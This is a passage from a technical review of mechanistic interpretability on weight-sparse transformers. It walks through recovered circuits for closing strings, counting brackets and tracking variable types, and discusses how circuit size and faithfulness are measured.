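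The correction can replace part of the model. In the circuit for closing lists, removing the final MLP layer increased the loss, but Gao and colleagues could compensate by rescaling a single channel that the layer read. They note that this is equivalent to the scale and shift that their algorithm fits to the logits. A circuit might therefore omit a layer that the model uses to set its confidence. But rescaling cannot fix wrong choices. If the circuit prefers the wrong completion on some prompts, increasing the scale raises the loss on those prompts. It helps to check accuracy as well as loss.

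#### Different circuits from different runs

Runs of the same search can differ even when their settings are identical. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) used learned masks over 74,160 nodes in a vision transformer, a model that processes images. Two such runs disagreed on about 3% of the nodes, or some 2,200, because GPU calculations are not exactly reproducible. Differences of this size between random seeds are therefore hard to distinguish from computational noise.

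Choosing new prompts can cause larger changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that attribution methods are unstable because a component's importance varies between inputs, the method averages it over a limited number of inputs, and a cutoff then turns small differences in score into different circuits. In GPT-2 small, importance still varied between inputs when exact interventions replaced the gradient estimates. This variation therefore probably affects learned masks too, although the study didn't test them. There may also be a stable core of important edges that simple overlap scores miss because they count every edge equally.

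Some searches are much more consistent. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG to study how four models choose between living and non-living nouns. They repeated the search on three random samples of prompts and found circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. Their prompts all followed one sentence template, which probably made the circuits more similar. Haider and colleagues also found very similar circuits from five random starts in Llama-3.2-1B.

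But even when runs agree, there may be a quite different circuit that the search never finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for one. After finding a circuit for the name task in GPT-2, they ran the search again with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Both circuits chose the right name on every test prompt, so we can't choose between them on accuracy.

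The same penalty would be easy to add to Gao and colleagues' objective. A thorough search would repeat the pruning with several random starts, then with new prompts, and finally with a penalty on the nodes already found. If the circuits differ, it helps to record which nodes appear in every run and compare the circuits on prompts outside the search set. The overlap alone isn't enough to tell whether the differences come from the search or from several mechanisms in the model.

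## Reading a recovered circuit: three worked examples

The search returns a list of nodes and the weights between them, which a person must then turn into an explanation. Gao and colleagues did this for three tasks: closing strings, counting brackets and tracking a variable's type. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, but each still took a researcher about a day, including the time spent deleting leftover nodes and checking each node's description by activation patching. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a node's activation with its value from another prompt and sees whether the output changes as the description predicts.

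The work follows roughly this order:

1. Label each node by comparing its activations on the two prompts of a pair, noting their signs and sizes.
2. Trace the edges from the input tokens to the logits, checking that the labels and the signs of the weights fit together.
3. Use the resulting description to predict what the model will do on a kind of prompt that the search never used.
4. Run the full, unpruned model on those prompts.

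The last step needs the unpruned model because, as *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found, a node can play a different role once its neighbours are removed. Readers can try the procedure with OpenAI's visualiser, which shows sample activations and the effect of ablation for each node in the released circuits. They can also download the model behind the bracket and variable circuits and run it on new prompts.

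### Closing strings

The string-closing circuit has to finish `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`. Its 12 nodes and 9 edges sit in two layers. An MLP layer at the start of the model works out which tokens are quotes and of which kind, and one attention head much later copies that information to the end of the string. (The head is in layer 10, counting from 0, because this older model is deeper than the eight-layer models in most of the study.)

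The embeddings of the two opening tokens differ on two residual channels, 205 and 207. Two MLP neurons read these channels, and both write to channels 985 and 460. Neuron 2790 detects double quotes, and neuron 863 detects single quotes.

| Node | Label | At `("` | At `('` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2790 | Double-quote detector | responds | little response |
| Neuron 863 | Single-quote detector | little response | responds |
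| Channel 985 | Quote detector | positive | positive |
| Channel 460 | Quote-type classifier | positive | negative |

Gao and colleagues refer to channels 985 and 460 as neurons in their text, but their diagram shows that these are the residual channels the two neurons write to.

The model turns its two quote detectors into two other signals because an attention head has to both find the opening quote and copy the right kind. The head finds the quote using a key from channel 985, which is large for either kind, and copies it using a value from channel 460, which differs between them. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 for its own kind of quote and 0 otherwise. If both neurons add their output to channel 985, while one adds to channel 460 and the other subtracts from it, channels 985 and 460 hold (1, 1) at a double quote and (1, −1) at a single quote. The head can then do the whole task with one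 query-key channel and one value channel.

At the last token, the query is positive, so the head attends most to the token with the largest key. Say the opening quote scores 5 and the other tokens score 0. In a three-token prompt, softmax then gives the quote 99% of the attention. The head writes to channel 83 a value of about +0.99 if the quote is double or −0.99 if it is single. A positive value there raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

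In a 100-token prompt with the same scores, the quote would get only 60% of the attention. The output would shrink to +0.60 or −0.60 but keep its sign if the other tokens contribute nothing. So if this description is right, the model should be less confident on long strings but still choose the correct quote.

#### Can the query be a constant?

The head has to look for an opening quote whatever the current token is, so the query does not need to vary. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query channel at one constant value on all of the pretraining text, not only on the task. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero, which removes the head's preference for quotes on that channel, raised it by 0.000147 nats. Both increases are tiny because most tokens in a program have nothing to do with closing a string, but comparing them shows that the constant keeps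 about 82% of the query's benefit. The simplification is good but not exact, because variation in the query helps a little on some text.

Gao and colleagues say they are confident that this mechanism is how the model closes strings on the task's prompts. Programs with several strings are harder. If a double-quoted string comes first and the current token is inside a single-quoted one, both opening tokens have a large key. None of the nine edges makes the head favor the later one, so the values +1 and −1 would roughly cancel and the circuit's accuracy would be close to chance. The full model probably does better, because on ordinary code the layer's output to channel 83 is near zero outside strings, even though most programs contain strings that have already closed. Running the model and the circuit on programs with several strings would show how much of the model's method the circuit lacks.

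### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model must complete `values = [[5, 3` with `]]` and `values = [5, 3` with `]`. The circuit comes from a larger model that, unlike the string-closing model, has attention sinks. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" of their explanation, which has three steps.

The embedding of `[` puts a signal on residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, a value channel in head 125 adds the three together, so it detects open brackets. The circuit doesn't use the embedding of the final token.

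Head 125 averages the detector's output over the whole context and writes the result to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth". The head's query is close to zero and its keys are the same at every token, so its attention scores are about equal and softmax gives every token about the same weight. A deeper list has more open brackets and so a larger average.

**Thresholding.** The answer is a choice between two tokens, so the model must turn a graded depth into a yes or no. Head 80 in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. When the depth is small, every token scores far below the attention sink, so the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When the depth is large enough, the tokens score above the sink and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which signals that a nested list needs closing. The final MLP layer reads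 this channel and makes `]]` the more likely completion.

#### The average, worked by hand

A calculation with invented numbers shows how sharp the threshold can be. Let the detector be 1 at each `[` and 0 elsewhere, so the average A is the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens, n. Let each token's score in head 80 be 150 × A, and let the sink's score be 13.5. The share of attention that goes to the tokens rather than the sink is then

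n·e^(150A) / (n·e^(150A) + e^13.5)

and the model predicts `]]` if the share is above one half.

| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 5% | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 99% | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 85% | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | 0.5% | `]`, wrong |

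On the short lists, doubling the average takes the head from almost off to almost fully on. The other two rows show failures caused by using an average. In this example, the model gets the nested list wrong once the context reaches 30 tokens. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix this, because a nested list in 40 tokens has the same average, 0.05, as a flat list in 20.

#### Two failures the circuit predicts

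Gao and colleagues tested both failures. The first attack puts an unmatched bracket in a comment above a flat list:

```
# Don't get distracted: [
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
```

The averaging head counts every `[` in the context, even inside the comment, so the model predicts `]]`. A person or a correct Python parser would ignore the comment.

The second attack is a long nested list. Each new element adds tokens but no open brackets, so the average falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Gao and colleagues call this context dilution. They lengthened the list to up to about 70 elements and measured both the probability of `]]` and the activation of channel 1249 in the unpruned model. The two fell together, and on the longer lists the model wrongly predicted `]`. Long lists could confuse a model in many ways, so the predicted change in a channel identified in advance is better evidence for the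 explanation than the wrong answer alone. A further test would be to raise channel 1249 by hand on a long list, with the text unchanged, and see whether the probability of `]]` recovers.

In the later version of their study, Gao and colleagues report that dilution also causes errors in dense models of similar ability. They conclude that the weakness doesn't come from weight-sparse training. Dense models may also count brackets by averaging, but the same mistake can have different causes. For instance, a model could have learned that long lists in its training text are usually flat. To settle this, researchers would need to find a quantity inside the dense model that shrinks as the list grows and that controls the choice of bracket.

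The description also suggests a test that uses no trick comment. Nothing in the three steps subtracts a bracket once it has closed, so the circuit as described measures how many lists have opened, not how many are still open. A complete list such as `[1, 2]` on an earlier line should therefore push the model towards `]]`, as the bracket in the comment does. If it doesn't, closing brackets must have an effect that the description leaves out.

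### What the tidy bracket diagram leaves out

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It leaves out another 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7 that the search found. For each omission, Gao and colleagues deleted some nodes and increased the activation of another node to compensate.

The omitted attention channels largely repeat layer 2's work. One head in layer 3 computes essentially the same average, and another copies layer 2's result. Together they amplify the nesting-depth signal on channel 1249, so scaling up layer 2's write to that channel can replace them.

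The 48 neurons belong to the final MLP layer, and scaling up channel 1079 compensates for removing them. To see whether the layer does anything more complicated on ordinary text, Gao and colleagues replaced the outputs in question with a linear function. This raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 for setting them to zero, so the linear function avoids 78% of the increase. A simple rescaling doesn't account for the remaining 22%.

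#### When rescaling hides superposition

A person who can multiply nodes as well as delete them may be able to make a tangled mechanism look clean.

Suppose two nodes, A and B, write to the same channel, and the model cares about a concept x. Suppose also that both nodes carry a second, unrelated concept y, with opposite signs:

A = x + y  and  B = x − y

The channel receives A + B = 2x because y cancels. If y is always 0 on the task's prompts, A and B are identical there, so a researcher could delete B, double A and get the same answers. The circuit would then show one node with one meaning. But on text where x and y are both 1, the real model writes 2 + 0 = 2 to the channel, while the simplified version writes 2 × 2 = 4. The real model needs B to cancel y, and it spreads the concept x over two nodes that also carry y.

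Tests on the task's own prompts can't detect this, because y never appears in them. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the two layers' writes to channel 1249 on pretraining text as well as on the task, and found them highly correlated on both. This result and the small drop in performance from the linear replacement described earlier are decent evidence that the repetition in layer 3 is harmless. Anyone who rescales a node should run the same check and name the rescaled nodes in the diagram's caption.

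### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit is for a task where the model has to remember what kind of object a variable holds. In this prompt, modelled on an example from Gao and colleagues, a few lines of unrelated code separate the assignment from the point where the model has to answer:

```
current = set()
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
current
```

The right continuation is `.add`, because `current` is a set. If the first line were `current = ""`, the right continuation would be `+=`.

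The difficulty is that the name and the type are at different tokens. The final `current` can look for earlier tokens that match its own name, and the obvious match is the `current` on the first line. But that token comes before `set()`, and in this kind of model information only moves forwards, so nothing at that position can depend on the type. The model gets round this with two attention heads:

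1. Head 73 in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At the `set()` token, it looks back to the name just before the equals sign and copies the embedding of `current` into the residual stream there. The `set()` token now carries both the type and the name.
2. Head 26 in layer 6 works at the final `current`. Its query comes from the embedding of `current`, and its key at the `set()` token comes from the copy that head 73 left. The two match, so the head attends to `set()` and copies the type to the final token, where the model reads out `.add`.

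The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 work similarly. An early head attaches information about one token to a later token so that a second head can find it.

This explanation is much less complete than the other two. Head 26 has 3 of the circuit's 4 query-key channels and 2 of its 3 value channels. Gao and colleagues say what the channels do as a group but don't give each one a label or sign. They present the algorithm as what they believe after inspecting the circuit. OpenAI says that circuits of this kind are harder to explain completely, but that partial explanations can still predict behaviour.

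Activation patching is also less useful here. The two prompts in a pair give the variable different values, `set()` or `""`, but the same name. Swapping an activation that carries only the name between the prompts changes nothing, so patching would make the first head's copying step look unimportant. Gao and colleagues make this point about the version of the task in which the name varies between pairs, and it also applies when every prompt uses `current`. Mean ablation can reveal the step, because the average activation doesn't carry the right name.

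Using one name throughout also leaves room for a shortcut, which is to check whether `set()` occurs anywhere above without connecting it to a name. Gao and colleagues report no adversarial prompts for this circuit, but the two-step explanation makes predictions that one could test on the unpruned model:

- If the code also contains `other = ""`, the final `current` should still lead to `.add`. A model that ignored names would have no way to tell which of the two values counts.
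- A long type annotation between the name and the equals sign should make the model less reliable, because head 73 mostly looks at recent tokens and the name would be further away.
- If the code first assigns `""` to `current` and later assigns `set()`, both values carry the right name. The explanation doesn't determine the answer, so a clear preference for the latest assignment would point to a missing part, perhaps a key that grows with position.

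### Labels that need a number as well as a name

A node's activation can take more than two values, although a label such as "quote detector" suggests that it is either on or off. One node in the bracket circuit takes three distinct values, for text outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. The dilution attack works because the size of the activation matters.

Gao and colleagues measured how common this is by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values learned in training. The circuits started at the usual target loss of 0.15 nats. Afterwards the average loss across tasks ranged from about 0.25 to 0.5, depending on the model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The results were noisy and some tasks were affected little, but in general an on-or-off description loses much of the information the nodes carry. Some key channels, for example, are easy to understand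 but don't act as detectors. Their values grow steadily through the context, so that a head attends more to recent tokens.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a circuit for English text that chooses between a question mark and a full stop. One value node is positive on question words such as "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns. The keys gradually shrink along the sentence, so the attention head gives more weight to earlier words. If the first word gets 70% of the attention and the second 30%, and the values are +1 for "do" and −1 for "you", then "do you" gives 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, while "you do" gives −0.4. The head can therefore tell a question from a statement by word order, although no single node represents word order. The replication presents this reading cautiously, because the keys only roughly decrease and the real attention pattern may be more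 subtle.

### How much a correct prediction proves

Predicting a new behaviour is a harder test than describing an old one, since a researcher who already knows the answers can usually find an explanation that fits them. Predicting failures is especially useful because many different mechanisms would close a short list correctly, but few would fail when a comment contains a stray bracket.

A circuit that matches the model's correct answers may still fail to reproduce its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately in dense models. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, the circuits tested with mean ablation agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuits chose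 the correct name.

Part of such a gap can arise because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where any small change may alter the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, and for the name task a gap remained in every configuration. Parts of the model outside the circuit explain much of it. When they added 63 omitted combinations of head and token position to the circuit published by Wang and colleagues, it reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, one automatically found circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

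These circuits consist of whole heads or the connections between them, so the percentages may not apply to single neurons and channels. But the underlying problem could easily be worse in a search like Gao and colleagues', which rewards a circuit for giving the right answer even where the full model gives the wrong one. Such a search first removes the nodes that push the model towards a mistake.

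The bracket failures, by contrast, come from the averaging mechanism itself. The same nodes give the right answer on a short list and the wrong one on a long list, and the circuit retains them. Mistakes caused by interference from elsewhere in the model would not appear in the pruned circuit, so studying its nodes would not predict them. A fair test therefore needs both adversarial prompts built from the explanation and a sample of the full model's ordinary mistakes, with the researcher writing down the circuit's prediction for each before running the model.

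## Circuit size: how it is counted and what it depends on

Gao and colleagues use circuit size as their main numerical measure of how interpretable a model is. For each of their 20 tasks, they search for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 nats and count its edges. They then take the geometric mean of the 20 counts.

Suppose three tasks have circuits of 10, 40 and 2,500 edges. The arithmetic mean is 850, nearly all of it from the third task. The geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 40 × 2,500, which is 100. Halving either the smallest or the largest circuit lowers the geometric mean to 79, whereas the arithmetic mean falls to 848 in the first case and 433 in the second. Because the geometric mean changes by the same factor whichever circuit is halved, it suits tasks of very different difficulty. But an average of 100 edges doesn't show that one circuit has 2,500, too many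 for anyone to read, so the individual counts matter too.

### Which edges to count

The search penalises nodes, but the reported size counts edges, so the search can select the circuit with the larger reported size. For example, it selects a circuit with 11 nodes and 30 edges over one with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The count also depends on whether an edge must connect two surviving nodes. Gao and colleagues count only the weights that do. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts every nonzero weight of a selected unit, which would give the string-closing circuit 41 edges instead of 9. Gao and colleagues also report this wider count for the three circuits they interpreted by hand, because it indicates how hard each circuit would be to trace without knowing the task in advance.

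| Circuit | Neurons and attention channels | All their edges | Traceable without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | They are optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | Possibly difficult |
| Counting brackets, with the parts left out of the diagram | 65 | 1,500 | Probably difficult |

The simplified bracket diagram has 4 edges, fewer than the string-closing circuit, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model.

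### Reading size and loss together

A circuit's size means nothing without its loss. The smallest possible circuit has no nodes, and on a balanced choice between two completions it can do no better than guessing, at 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues therefore repeat the search at many target losses and plot the results as a curve for each model. To compare two models, one picks a loss and reads off the two sizes. The curves can cross, as in this invented example:

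| Target loss | Edges in model A | Edges in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 200 |

Model A's circuits look simpler than the other model's at 0.15, but more complex when the circuits need to be accurate.

Sheng and Fu (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers of about the same shape as Gao and colleagues' to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then compared circuit sizes after reinforcement learning from three starting points. The ranking of the three by size changed when the permitted loss rose from 0.04 to 0.08. At each of the five losses they tried, the ranking was the same whether they counted each query and key as one node or as two.

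Two circuits of equal size can also have different parts. When Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one whose weights were 75% zero, the most important groups of connections overlapped by about 0.16, roughly what random selection would give.

### The 16-fold difference

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and pruned both on every task. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges, and the ratio was similar at every target loss. The match in pretraining loss matters because a weak model might have small circuits just from having learned less.

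Part of the difference comes from counting edges, which makes dense circuits look especially large. The sparse string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Sixteen times as many edges would be 144, which is about the number connecting eight or nine each of reads, neurons and writes in a dense MLP layer. That is around 25 nodes, only about twice as many as in the sparse circuit. The comparison is still fair, because the extra edges are real weights that a reader of the dense circuit would have to understand. But "16 times smaller" doesn't mean that the dense model uses 16 times as many neurons.

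The replication on English stories avoids this problem by counting nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss for choosing between "he" and "she" and between "him" and "her". For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. These results support the direction of the original result but not the factor of 16, and they show that the benefit varies between tasks.

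The replication also found that absolute circuit sizes depend heavily on how the search treats the rest of the model. Setting deleted nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. The final normalisation step also amplifies the signals left in a pruned model. When the replication fixed the normalisation factors at their values in the unpruned model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. A circuit may therefore have as few as ten nodes partly because of amplification that the full model doesn't apply.

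### Trading capability for smaller circuits

To see how training choices affect circuit size, Gao and colleagues plot each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size at a task loss of 0.15. Lower is better on both measures. The best combinations form a frontier, along which lowering one measure means raising the other.

When the total number of weights is fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights (L0) makes circuits smaller but raises pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of layers shifts the frontier between circuit size and pretraining loss. If L0 also stays fixed as the model gets wider, circuits get smaller and pretraining loss falls.

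A bigger model can have smaller circuits because each node has fewer connections and there are more places to put them. Suppose an eight-layer model has 400,000 nonzero weights and its width doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 residual channels. The number of neurons doubles, so the average neuron goes from about 8.2 connections to 4.1. The total number of weights, N, rises from about 100 million to 400 million. Specifying which of them are nonzero takes approximately

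L0 × log₂(eN / L0) bits

or 9.4 bits per nonzero weight before the change and 11.4 after it. The wider model can store more in the pattern of its connections even though it has no more of them.

In *Sparse Transformer*, extra width likewise made up for a tighter limit on active neurons. The researchers note that mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute. But the researchers extracted circuits from only one of their 35 models, so their formula relates width and sparsity to loss, not to circuit size.

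#### Why more training can enlarge circuits

Training on more text lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes Gao and colleagues' circuits larger, and the frontier does not improve overall. They don't give a reason, but a plausible one is that the model has to fit more behaviours into the same number of nonzero weights, so more of its nodes serve several functions and each task needs extra nodes to cancel the interference. If so, training longer would have much the same effect as moving along the frontier towards capability. Whatever the cause, a model whose training stopped early may look more interpretable than a fully trained one, which is another reason to compare models at equal pretraining loss.

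#### The limit at tens of millions of weights

The 2026 conference version of the study still describes scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge for Gao and colleagues. Barez and colleagues say the same in their November 2026 survey.

Raising only the number of nonzero weights (L0) makes circuits larger, so the total number of weights has to rise too. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion in total. With eight layers, it would need about 23,000 residual channels, 11 times the usual width, and a GPU would still have to process nearly all the zeros. Training also makes poor use of the extra width. Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons and think their method explores the possible patterns of connections inefficiently. They suggest better ways of reviving dead neurons, and sparse models divided into experts that run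 only when needed.

Yan and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model of this size to compare with their own method. It had 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third as many as the layers of GPT-2 small contain. On two of four tasks, ablating its circuits hardly reduced performance or even improved it. This is a reason for caution about larger models, but it doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' approach, because the model had no limit on its activations and Yan and colleagues chose the circuits by gradient attribution, which had done worse than learned masks in the original study.

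### What "smallest" means

The "smallest" circuit in a study is only the smallest one the search found. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives four increasingly strict definitions of a minimal circuit. Each relies on a pass-or-fail test, such as an average loss of at most 0.15 nats.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

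- Node 1 copies x₂.
- Nodes 2 and 3 both copy x₁.
- Nodes 4 and 5 are both 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.
- Node 6 is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit passes if, with its deleted nodes set to 0, it outputs x₂ for every input.

| Notion | Requirement for a passing circuit | Example | Why it fails the next requirement |
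|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove alone | Nodes 1 to 6 | Node 6 can go |
| Locally minimal | Every component is impossible to remove alone | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Nodes 2 and 3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | No set of components can go, whether one or several | Nodes 2 and 4 | Node 1 alone also passes |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components | Node 1 | |

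In the second row, removing only node 2 leaves nodes 1 and 3, which give the wrong answer whenever x₁ is 1. Removing only node 3 has the same effect. Removing both leaves only node 1, which always gives the right answer. A researcher who removed one node at a time would think all three were essential.

#### What learned masks guarantee

Gao and colleagues' search guarantees only quasi-minimality, the weakest notion of minimality. It uses bisection to find a number k such that the top k nodes reach the target and the top k − 1 do not, so the last of those k nodes can't be removed alone. The circuit often isn't locally minimal, since Gao and colleagues had to delete leftover nodes by hand. Removing such nodes one at a time until no single node can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. Even after testing pairs as well, a removable group of three could remain.

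Deleting components one at a time would guarantee subset-minimality if the test were monotonic, so that adding components to a passing circuit could never make it fail. Then, if a whole group could be removed, any one member could also be removed alone, because putting the others back would not make the circuit fail. Task loss is not monotonic, since adding node 2 to node 1 makes the toy circuit fail, and adding one half of an offsetting pair can raise a language model's loss.

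Hadad and colleagues obtain a monotonic test by requiring a verification program to prove that a circuit matches the model over whole continuous ranges of inputs and replacement activations. They can then find a lower limit on circuit size. For example, if every passing circuit needs component P and either Q or R, no circuit with fewer than two components can pass. In some runs on small image classifiers, the circuit found by deleting components one at a time matched this limit, so it was the smallest possible.

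Proof is slow even at that scale. When the test covered only ranges of inputs, finding a circuit for recognising handwritten digits took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second when testing on samples. The proved circuits were also larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. Transformers remain hard for these verification programs.

For language models, a published circuit size is an upper bound on the true minimum. The 16-fold result is a ratio of two such bounds. If the search overestimates the minimum by a larger factor in dense models, the true ratio is lower than 16.

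### From small to understandable

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. A circuit with few edges can still contain nodes that nobody can describe. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* sampled nonzero weights from one of Gao and colleagues' models and, for about 15% of them, found a short description that reliably predicted when the weight mattered. The share was 1.5% or less in two dense models, but most of the weights sampled from the sparse model still lack such a description.

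An edge count also ignores how much information a node's value carries. Gao and colleagues argue that, besides showing that a node is active exactly when some concept is present, one has to explain the strength of its activation or show that the strength doesn't matter.

Their binarisation experiment, which forces every node in a circuit to take one of two values, tests the second possibility. It replaces an activation x with a lower value ℓ or an upper value r:

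output = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

To choose starting values, they try cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations. For each cutoff, they average the activations below it to get ℓ and those above it to get r, then keep the pair that harms task performance least. Training then adjusts both values while gradually sharpening a smooth function into the step.

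Suppose a node's value is 0 outside lists, 0.5 inside a flat list and 1 inside a nested one. With ℓ = 0.25 and r = 1, the cutoff is 0.625. After binarisation, the node still separates nested lists from flat ones, which is all the bracket task requires, but no longer distinguishes a flat list from no list. So the node's magnitude may matter in other text even when binarisation leaves the task loss unchanged.

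Gao and colleagues report that they could often binarise a task's circuit, treating each node as simply on or off, though the results were very noisy. For a given number of nonzero weights (L0), wider models had smaller circuits, which were generally easier to binarise. At a fixed total size, models with a higher L0 had larger circuits, but these were also generally easier to binarise. Perhaps a model with few connections saves weights by using one node for several levels of a quantity, while a model with more connections can use a separate node for each. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation. If the trend is real, making a model as sparse as possible will give smaller circuits that are harder to binarise, so adding width is the safer way to get circuits that are both small and easy to binarise.

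Binarisation can be stricter than necessary, since a node with three levels may still have a clear description. Neither binarisation nor the edge count can replace reading the circuit.

All of these measurements concern simple choices in short pieces of code or text. Commenting on the forum post that announced Gao and colleagues' study, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to much larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Gao and colleagues expect that, even on optimistic assumptions, complex behaviours in more capable models would have extremely large circuits, because the method's nodes and edges are so fine-grained. The string-closing circuit has 9 edges and took about a day to interpret. At that rate, a circuit of 10,000 edges would take one person more than four years of working days. Gao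 and colleagues think AI systems may have to do this work. They also consider a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

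## Measuring faithfulness: what to replace and what to compare

A circuit can be small and readable without being the part of the model that does the task. To check whether it is, researchers run the model with some of its activations replaced. The circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when they replace everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the model fails when they replace only the circuit. Both results depend on what they replace the activations with and which property of the output they compare.

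### Keeping the circuit and deleting it

Arora and colleagues score both tests using the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the task's prompts. Call this margin m. They set ablated nodes to their mean activation over a dataset. If M is the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, R the rest of the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with every node ablated, then

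faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness in this sense is a sufficiency score, with 1 for a perfect circuit. Rai and colleagues used the same formula. Completeness measures how much of the ability remains without the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

Suppose the full model has a margin of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when everything is ablated. The margin is 3.65 with the circuit alone and 1.2 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 3.15/3.5 = 0.90, and completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.20. The circuit recovers 90% of the margin that ablation can remove, and deleting the circuit removes 80% of it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports the second percentage directly, as a necessity score called "kill".

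Gao and colleagues' search already optimises for a low task loss, so deletion is the more informative test of their circuits. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, the task loss rose far higher. Ablating larger circuits raised it slightly more.

Li and Subramani turn their comparison with random sets of nodes into a score:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / (accuracy of the full model)

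If the full model scores 90%, ablating a random set of equal size lowers this to 80%, and ablating the circuit lowers it to 35%, necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5. By this measure the Boolean logic circuits were barely necessary, even though the coarse ones used much the same heads and layers from one example to the next. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also subtract the damage to other tasks. If deleting a circuit removes 80% of the margin on its own task and an average of 30% on the model's other tasks, its net score is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

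Backup heads in GPT-2 small can compensate when the primary heads, which normally copy the right name, are replaced. This can make the primary heads look unimportant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored both groups by how much replacing them lowered the margin, and got 0.14 for the primary heads and 0.74 for the backups. They then replaced random sets of heads together while holding some later heads at their original values, so those later heads could not compensate. Averaged over many such choices, the scores were 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

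### Loss, margin or the whole distribution

Task loss, the logit margin and KL divergence can lead to three different conclusions about how faithful the same circuit is. In this invented example, the margin is 0 when every node is ablated, and the KL divergence is computed over only the two possible completions.

| | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.03 each |
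| Prompt 4 | −1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |

The circuit and the full model have the same average margin, so faithfulness is exactly 1. The circuit's task loss is 0.13 nats, well within the usual target, while the full model's is 0.36. But the model gets prompt 4 wrong and the circuit gets it right. KL divergence reveals this mismatch, with more than 90% of the total coming from that prompt. The GPT-2 circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested failed in the same way.

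Task loss gives a better score to a circuit that outperforms the model than to one that matches it. The average margin between the two logits lets errors in opposite directions cancel, and it is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a mechanism that detects the end of a string but not the type of quote. KL divergence over the whole vocabulary avoids both problems, but the circuit has to reproduce the probability of every other token, which may require many more nodes.

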